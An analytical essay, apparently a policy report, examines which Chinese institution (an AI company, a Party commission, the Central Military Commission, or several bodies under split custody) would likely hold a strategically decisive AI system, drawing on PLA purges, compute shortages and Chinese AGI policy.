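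A shortage of candidates might explain the delay instead. Officers usually must spend three to five years at one grade before promotion, and Fravel found that the purges had cut the pool eligible for the PLA's top regional and service commands by more than a third. Xi has been rebuilding slowly. Xinhua's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026) reported that he promoted two officers to full general in July.

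Hung Yao-nan of Tamkang University in Taiwan does not believe that Xi lacks candidates. At a seminar reported by the Taiwanese site Newtalk, he said that leaving the seats empty lets one man make a collective body's decisions and gives him absolute control. James Char, a security scholar in Singapore quoted in The Straits Times, does not expect the commission to fill up before the Party congress in late 2027. He also cites the old rule of Chinese politics that whoever controls the PLA controls the Party. Candidates are in short supply, but Xi could probably have found one or two generals by now if he had really wanted colleagues on the commission.

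### What the army's newspaper insists on

Xi might hope that AI will make him less dependent on officers he does not trust. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argued in Foreign Affairs in March 2026 that China's leaders may look to AI decision-support systems to compensate for a weak and inexperienced officer corps. If they are right, a powerful model would partly solve the principal-agent problem, because Xi would need fewer officers to interpret events and plan operations for him.

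Lim looked at how the military discusses this idea in the PLA Daily, the CMC's official newspaper. He collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He searched the full text for Chinese phrases meaning, for example, that the commander decides or that humans bear final responsibility. The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

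About two-thirds of the rise comes from greater coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems increased from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, so the newspaper would have printed about 117 articles of this kind in 2025 if the proportion had stayed the same. The main finding is that the newspaper has kept its position on human command while covering AI much more.

*China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (The Star, 2025) describes a typical article, published on New Year's Eve in 2024. The article accepted AI for data analysis, simulation and planning, but said it must remain a tool guided by human judgement. It argued that commanders can adapt to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI is limited by its algorithms.

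Lim acknowledges that counting phrases has limits. No person or classifier judged the meaning of each article, so the numbers measure how often the newspaper used certain wording. The newspaper prints only what the institution authorises, and its articles are weak evidence of what officers think in private. Lim treats the count as evidence of an official commitment. That commitment is public, but it concerns command in war and does not bind the CMC on which organisation should own an AI system.

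The articles mostly defend human command on professional grounds. Arguments about the battlefield and the chain of command outnumbered arguments about Party control by more than 20 to one. Lim warns against reading too much into this, since officers who defend the commander's role are also defending their own standing against algorithms and politicians. If Xi wanted a machine to replace part of his officer corps, he would probably have to impose it on the PLA.

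Xi would also have to worry about the data a military system learned from. A system that recognises ships in satellite images depends mainly on sensors, but one that advises on readiness or logistics depends on reports from officers, who may have watched their superiors disappear for disappointing Xi. The CMC's disciplinary rules, issued at the end of 2025, warned against "fabricated training results". The PLA Daily mentioned data fabrication six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Yet Lim found no article that connected pressure from the purges to false data in military AI, and he cannot tell whether officers have missed the connection or cannot publish it.

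A frontier model's intelligence would not be enough to solve this problem. The model might detect inconsistencies that a human adviser missed, but it would still need some honest information to compare the reports with. Civilian officials falsify data too, so keeping the system outside the PLA would reduce the problem only if the model could also draw on sources the army did not control.

### A weak commission or a personal instrument?

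The CMC's empty seats could mean that the commission has become too weak to run a frontier AI programme, or that it has become Xi's personal instrument, which would make it a more attractive place for him to keep a decisive system.

The commission itself appears weak. Wuthnow writes that it no longer works as a forum where Xi can hear military advice and settle decisions. Neither remaining member has commanded troops in the field. A frontier programme would need someone to buy scarce chips, choose between forces that wanted the same computers, and supervise the work for years. Two of the purged members, Li Shangfu and Zhang Youxia, had run the PLA's system for buying weapons, and Li's accusers said he had "polluted" the system. Lim cites an estimate that permanent appointees fill barely a fifth of the military's key leadership positions.

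Some evidence suggests that vacancies slow the PLA down. Bonny Lin, who directs the China Power Project at CSIS, compared how quickly it responded to events in Taiwan. In 2024 it began large exercises within three or four days of something Beijing objected to. In 2025 it took 19 days in one case and 12 in another, and the first of these drills was smaller and less well planned. The command responsible for Taiwan had no commander for about nine months that year. Lin accepts that political caution could also explain the delays.

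The purges have disrupted routine work less. Suyash Desai, a researcher on the Chinese military, found that the number of exercises near the Indian border stayed roughly constant despite the purges there, though their quality may have changed. An AI programme would be much less routine than an annual exercise, so Lin's evidence is probably the better guide.

The same vacancies also support the case for the CMC as Xi's instrument. The Institute for the Study of War argues that Xi could refill the commission with loyalists or leave it small, and that either way it would become an extension of his will. A leader who wanted a system used only on his order might prefer a body in which nobody could argue with him. If the commission is now largely ceremonial, as Lim suggests, a system under the CMC would in practice be under Xi's own office.

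That office may not be entirely reliable either. The Institute for the Study of War cites an unconfirmed report that Xi also purged Zhong Shaojun, who was his secretary for decades and ran the CMC's General Office until 2024. The report's source has been right about earlier arrests, but the Party has not announced any action against Zhong. If the report is true, even Xi's closest aides can lose his trust, and he would still need such people to run a system under his personal control.

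Both conclusions can be right, because an obedient commission is not necessarily a capable one. Training a frontier model and improving it every few months takes a large organisation with stable management, which the CMC currently lacks. Guarding a finished copy and approving each important use of it would take far fewer staff, and a small, obedient commission might suit Xi well for that. The purges therefore make a military-run frontier programme less likely, but they give Xi more reason to want final decisions about a finished system to go through the CMC.

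The weakness could also be temporary. In his CSIS essay, Wuthnow points out that the 2015 and 2016 reforms also disrupted the PLA, which came out stronger. He expects the next generation of generals to be better educated and more comfortable with technology. Hart thinks Xi may look for officers with experience of using AI systems. A commission filled with such officers in late 2027 could manage a large AI programme much better than the present commission, though its members would have little standing to tell Xi that the programme was failing.

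Xi could also bring civilians into the CMC. Hart suggests he might do this if he decided the PLA could not correct itself, and a civilian vice-chairman could give the Party a second view of any military AI programme. But the post has traditionally gone to the next leader, as it did to Xi in 2010. Hart would be surprised if Xi filled it soon, because that would look like choosing an heir.

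## Which body would most likely hold a strategically decisive system?

Four arrangements are plausible for a strategically decisive system, and each divides custody and authority to use it differently.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights and computers | Who decides what the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Company custody | The company that built it, on its own or rented machines | The company's managers, within the civilian regulators' rules |
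| Party commission | The company or a state laboratory, under guard | Xi, through a special commission that directs the ministries, the company and the PLA |
| Military custody | An organisation under the CMC | Xi as the CMC's chairman, and the commanders below him |
| Split custody | The company, the PLA and perhaps the Ministry of State Security, each with a copy | Each body for its own copy, within limits that Xi sets |

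The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which covers events up to June 2026, forecasts that Beijing will steer its AI companies long before it seizes one. In AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, China gathers its AI chips into one national project. Both treat the Chinese state as the single holder of a strategically decisive system and do not specify whether civilians or generals would control it.

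### The company keeps it

A decisive system would most likely begin on a company's computers and would stay there unless someone moved it. The other arguments for company custody are that Beijing could get what it wanted without moving the system, and that moving it would do damage.

The Cairo Review expects Beijing to begin by tightening a developer's licensing, strengthening the Party's presence inside the company, requiring government access, controlling its supply of computing, and giving it direct instructions. Officials could then use a private developer as a national asset while it kept its name and owners. Seizure would be riskier, because frontier developers rely on customers, freedom to experiment, and engineers who can leave. A nationalised developer that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with plenty of state computing. Chinese policy documents on talent, pay and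 support for private firms suggest that officials know this.

Chinese AI companies do not publicly release every model they control. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back Qwen 3 Max while publishing most of the Qwen family. Some Chinese legal experts want the state to require companies to withhold the most dangerous models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) traces the tiered controls that the experts discussed in May 2026 to Chen Bing of Nankai University.

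The top tier of Chen Bing's plan covers core technology that affects national security, which developers would in principle keep unpublished or open only to a strictly limited group. Huang Li, another scholar, proposes sorting models by what they can do and barring developers from publishing weights that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. That rule would probably have barred the publication of GLM-5.3's weights.

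These are proposals from scholars, although by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the same logic to the public. The draft export list that followed in October was much more lenient towards open release. Chen Bing's plan also does not settle who would hold the weights. Either a company or a state laboratory that had taken them over could comply by keeping them private.

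The case for leaving the system with the company is weaker when the system is decisive. Lost growth and unhappy engineers are good reasons not to seize an ordinary successful company, but Xi might accept both to secure a lasting advantage over the United States. The Cairo Review itself names five conditions under which Beijing would consider harsher measures:

- One company or model becomes indispensable and resists the state's guidance.
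- A model causes a serious security or political incident.
- China faces war, an acute crisis, or sanctions that threaten its computing supply.
- American or allied developers cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
- Companies move their computing or ownership offshore in ways that Beijing finds unacceptable.

A decisive Chinese system would make its developer indispensable at once, so any real resistance from managers would meet the first condition. Even then, the Review expects instructions and compulsory access, with expropriation as a last resort, which suggests the company would keep custody. But managers who had to follow instructions would have lost authority over the system's main uses. The CAC and the other regulators would matter less too, since their rules mostly concern public services and exports. A company under ordinary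 regulation would probably control the system only until the leadership understood what the company had built.

### A Party commission takes charge

The argument for a special commission has four premises.

1. A decisive system would have civilian and military uses, so the ministries and the CMC would both claim it.
2. Neither side can give orders to the other, so only a Party body above both could settle the matter.
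3. Xi would want to settle it through a body he controls.
4. China has too little computing power to support several rival projects.

The defence law supports the first two claims, because it separates authority over weapons from authority over research and industry without saying who decides when a technology falls under both. The special committee that Zhou Enlai chaired from 1962 is the obvious precedent. Xi's record supports the claim about his preferences, since he chairs the military-civil fusion commission and originally chaired the cyberspace commission.

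The shortage of computing power is the strongest practical reason for China to pool its chips in a single project. Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power and was about two years behind as a result. He also estimated that matching one Nvidia chip takes four from Huawei. He may have overstated the shortage to investors, and spending suggests a smaller gap. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion, about a ninth as much. On either figure, a Chinese developer that shares the country's chips with half a dozen rivals cannot match the largest American training runs, but a single project might.

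AI 2027 extends this reasoning in a scenario where China sees in 2026 that it is falling behind and sends every new AI chip it makes or smuggles to one site, the Centralized Development Zone. The site has millions of chips and a tenth of the world's AI computing power, about as much as a single leading American developer. China steals the best American model in early 2027 and stays a few months behind.

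By early December 2026 there was no public sign of such a zone. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights 11 days later, while DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba kept developing competing models. These companies would have struggled to keep up that pace if all new chips had gone to one site since early in the year. If Liang's figure is right, the zone is also impossible for now, because China has 5 per cent of America's computing and therefore less than 5 per cent of the world's. China's spending would allow for a zone of nearly the forecast size, but only if almost all of the money went there.

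The forecast could still be early rather than wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same group, AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event due at the end of 2026 would arrive in late 2027. But the grading stopped before the Chinese project was due to begin, and it predates the hacking models of 2026, so it may understate the pace since. Any decision by Xi to pool the country's chips would also depend on politics, so there is no reason to expect its timing to follow benchmark progress.

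Civilian officials have centralised some of the resources a national project would need. In February the head of the State Council agency that supervises central state-owned companies urged them to act as key providers of AI computing (China Daily, *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*, 2026). In October a new company, China National Data Group, opened in the planned city of Xiong'an to develop data resources and support the country's AI ambitions (China Daily, *New data group to boost digital economy, AI*, 2026). These steps give the state more of the computers and data that developers need, but leave model development to competing firms.

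State media seem comfortable with that competition. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes Kimi K3 as one member of a "China team". A leadership that sees several private companies as one national team has less reason to merge them, at least while none is far ahead.

A commission's main difficulty is that it has no engineers or computers. Its members have other jobs, and its office would probably be inside a ministry that does not build models. The builders of the atomic bomb worked under the same kind of committee, which succeeded because it only had to allocate resources and settle disputes. A commission for AI could do the same and leave the work to the company, but it would have to be faster and would need a small permanent office with technical staff who could make decisions between meetings.

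Someone close to Xi would also have to lead the body. In mid-2026, Cai Qi was rumoured to be joining the AI talks with the United States, which would have signalled Xi's personal authority, according to The Cairo Review. He Lifeng, who oversees the economy, led the talks instead. That choice suits trade negotiations, but it doesn't show whom Xi would trust with a decisive system.

A Party commission, either a new one or an existing one with extra powers, would most likely make the major decisions about a system with many uses, but it is much less likely to have custody of the system. If Xi created a new commission in secret, outsiders might learn of it months later, as they did with the science commission's first meetings.

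### The CMC takes custody

A system that could decide a contest between states would have military effects, and Chinese leaders might classify it as a major weapon. The CMC holds China's other decisive weapons, its chairman must approve their development, and its units are used to guarding secrets. Copying the weights would take less than a day. Together these are a straightforward argument for military custody, and American behaviour makes that argument easier to make in Beijing.

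In early June, reports said the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. Two people told Reuters, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use the model against Chinese interests. Anthropic had earlier refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's reaction to that refusal as proof that Washington would not let a company's values override national security. A general in Beijing could reasonably argue that China should be no more relaxed about its own companies.

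The same article found no evidence that Chinese AI developers were deeply involved with the military industry, whereas Anthropic had engineers working inside the American agency. The visits to Zhipu that American investigators have since reported weaken this contrast, but nobody has shown publicly that Zhipu's staff did any work for the visitors.

If the PLA took custody of a model without the developer's researchers and computers, the model would soon fall behind American ones. The purges have also left the CMC with few people who could manage a large technical programme.

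The case for leaving the system with the company would weaken as the system became more capable at AI research, because much of that case rests on the company's researchers. If the system could do most of their work, including designing its own successor (which AI researchers call recursive self-improvement), whoever held it would mainly need computers and electricity. Xi could reassign computers in weeks, whereas the PLA would take years to build a first-rate research staff.

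If there were only one copy of the system, a mistake by an inexperienced military team could set the programme back, and officers who feared Xi would be reluctant to tell him about it. Exclusive military custody therefore seems unlikely in peacetime. A war over Taiwan would make it much more likely, because the mobilisation law would apply and commanders could argue that they needed the system immediately.

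### Several bodies hold copies

Weights are easy to copy, so Xi would not have to choose one holder, and the different users have reasons to want their own copies. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, and Xu Lei argue in *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* that China publishes model weights partly to defend its security and sovereignty. Cheung and Wang explain that a closed model from a Chinese company keeps data inside the country, but the company can still cut off its users at any time, a risk that only a copy of the weights removes.

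Their discussion concerns published models, but the reasoning applies more strongly to an unpublished one. The PLA would not want to send war plans to a company's servers, and the company would not want soldiers to interrupt its research whenever they had a question. Giving each side its own copy would solve both problems. Bargaining between agencies would tend to produce the same result, since it is an easy compromise. A ruler who feared rivals might also prefer that no single organisation had a monopoly.

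Every copy of a decisive model would need its own guards, engineers and computers, and the theft of any copy could permanently end China's advantage. China's leaders keep most of their nuclear warheads in one depot, and they might also keep the model in one place.

Xi could reduce that risk without giving up the copies. One body could store the encrypted weights while another kept the key, so that neither could start the system alone. He could also control who gets the chips to run it. If the PLA had 100 chips and a company had 10,000, the company could do about 100 times as much work with the same model. Whoever allocated the chips could therefore decide how much each side could do with its copy, and could change the balance in a crisis by moving chips between them.

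Today civilians would mostly allocate the computing power. The NDRC coordinates computing policy, companies own the large clouds, and the state-owned firms that Beijing wants to provide AI computing answer to the State Council. An organisation under the CMC might have full custody of its copy of the system and still need civilian agencies to supply enough machines to run it widely.

Split custody is the most likely arrangement for a finished model. The company would probably keep the training data, the unfinished versions and the research staff, while the PLA received tested releases. Major uses would need approval from Xi or a Party body. The system's purpose would determine which organisations received copies.

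### Three kinds of system

A model that can break into computer networks has obvious uses for the PLA's Cyberspace Force and the Ministry of State Security, which both spy on foreign networks. Defenders would want it too, because it could find flaws that banks and power companies need to repair. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, has publicly called for China to develop its own Mythos, according to The Straits Times. He has a commercial interest in the idea because 360 sells to government agencies.

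The Ministry of State Security is a serious contender to hold such a system. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. He was not asking to hold a model, but a ministry that assesses the danger would be well placed to ask for access. Any advantage from exploiting flaws might not last, since defenders repair them once they know about them. This would favour quick and secret use, so the two intelligence organisations would probably receive copies early, while the developer was still improving the original.

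A general system that speeds up research and industry would get its value from thousands of laboratories, factories and software teams using it at once, which would take most of the country's computing. The CMC would have trouble managing use on that scale, and locking the system in a military network would waste most of its value. A company overseen by a Party commission would be best suited to hold it. The PLA would still want a copy for weapons research, and the commission would have to decide how much computing to take from the economy to run it.

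A system that planned and directed military operations would probably belong to the CMC from the start. It would need secret data on Chinese and foreign forces, which civilian companies do not have, and few civilians would have a use for it. A company might supply the underlying general model, as DataExa seems to have done on a smaller scale with Tianji. The PLA would then add the secret data on its own machines. Xi might insist on a second copy outside the command that used the system, so that others could check the system's advice.

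| Power | Network-breaking model | General system for research and industry | Military planning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making rules | The CMC for the PLA's copy, and civilian security agencies for the others | Party leaders, through the NDRC and other ministries | The CMC |
| Paying | The company at first, then the PLA and the Ministry of State Security | The company, with state funds and computing | The defence budget, after a company has paid for the underlying model |
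| Custody | The company, the Cyberspace Force and the Ministry of State Security | The company and its cloud operators, under guard, with a copy for the PLA | CMC organisations |
| Authority to use | The CMC for military attacks, and the ministry for its own spying | A Party commission for major uses, and managers for routine ones | Xi as CMC chairman, then commanders |
| Appointing and removing | Each body for its own staff, with Party leaders able to replace the heads | The company's board, under strong Party influence | The CMC |

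The entries are inferences from how these bodies work now. The general system is the hardest to place because it could do the work of the other two. It could both find software flaws and plan an air campaign, so the CMC's claim to it would grow with each demonstrated military use. A general system might therefore start in the middle column and gradually come under the custody arrangements in the other columns as different bodies adapted their own copies.

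### What does Beijing want from general AI?

How quickly the leadership would claim such a system depends partly on whether it is looking for one. Johnson (2025), a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that it is. Johnson sees two connected goals in Chinese policy. One is to achieve breakthroughs in general models, so that China controls the technology itself, and the other is to spread AI through the economy, which brings growth and political legitimacy.

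Johnson traces the first goal to the 2017 AI plan, which listed mathematical models and theory for general AI among its research targets. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that scientists should venture into AI's uncharted territory. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two ministries backed a new institute for artificial general intelligence (AGI). By 2023 the city had a formal policy to explore new paths toward AGI, and Shanghai began its own programme in April 2025. That month Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. According to Johnson, AGI-linked targets entered national planning with the AI Plus plan of August 2025.

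A report on AI in Wuhan by Georgetown's CSET also describes AGI as a goal that the national government shares with companies and research institutes. The companies are open about it. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

Other writers think China emphasises applications. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate in which a sceptic discusses Liang Wenfeng's meeting with Premier Li Qiang in early 2025. The sceptic argues that if Liang hoped to win Li's support for AGI, he seems to have left with little more than phones, computers and AI Plus. American Affairs argues that Americans judge the contest by the measures they prefer, such as benchmarks and the date of AGI, and neglect those China emphasises. It says Beijing clearly wants to lead the world in AI.

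Xi's July 2026 speech to the Shanghai AI conference, printed in People's Daily (2026), fits the sceptical reading. He described AI as a new engine of growth that was moving from the digital world to the physical one, and asked countries to encourage open source, industrial development and practical uses. But he was speaking to foreign guests, and no leader would describe a plan for lasting strategic advantage on such an occasion.

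Johnson argues convincingly that Beijing cares about frontier models as well as about spreading them, but he is less convincing that it has organised itself to build AGI. Several of his examples use "general AI" to mean ordinary general-purpose models, such as a competition in Inner Mongolia that promoted industrial applications. By describing parts of the AI Plus plan as "AGI-adjacent", he concedes that the plan aims at something else. The five-year plan that followed in March 2026 only proposed to explore AGI.

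All of Johnson's evidence comes from civilian and Party bodies. If he is right, the leadership is already pursuing general AI through civilian planners, state institutes and companies, and a Party commission would be the natural next step if one project took a clear lead. If the sceptics are right, a company might have a decisive system for some time before any senior official asked who should control it.

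### Would leaders notice in time?

All four arrangements depend on China's leaders recognising a decisive system while they could still choose who held it. There are some reasons to expect that they would. Chinese officials have written about a sudden leap in AI capability, and they discussed unreleased models with companies in June and July. Mythos alarmed them before any Chinese company had an equivalent. The Straits Times reports that warnings from Anthropic's researchers about AI escaping human control have also attracted attention in China.

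But the alarm over Mythos came after an American company had announced what its model could do. Officials had much less help with GLM-5.3, which Zhipu tested with partners it chose and then published. A company does not have to register a model that it never offers to the public, and no Chinese agency has both the technical skill to judge such a model and the power to act. The Cairo Review warns that self-improving AI will not arrive at one unmistakable moment like the first atomic test in New Mexico. Officials would probably see a series of good results, each slightly better than the last, and disagree about whether any of them was decisive.

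How the news reached Xi would affect who received the system. If managers told the Party officials who supervise them, civilian leaders would hear first and could propose a commission. If Cyberspace Force officers saw the system during a visit to the company, the CMC could ask Xi for custody before any ministry had prepared an argument. If the breakthrough happened abroad, officials would look for the best Chinese equivalent, and several companies would compete to be chosen, each with a reason to exaggerate its system's abilities.

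Leaders could also act too early and take over a company whose results later proved ordinary. That would frighten every other developer, and the next one to make an important advance might hide it.

Publishing the weights of a strategically decisive system would be a mistake that could not be reversed. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little at present, partly because the United States already has stronger models and is the only actor with enough computing power to threaten China with the published ones. That reasoning would no longer hold if a Chinese company moved ahead. If its managers followed their usual practice and published the weights before anyone in Beijing understood the results, the American armed forces could download the system as easily as the PLA could.
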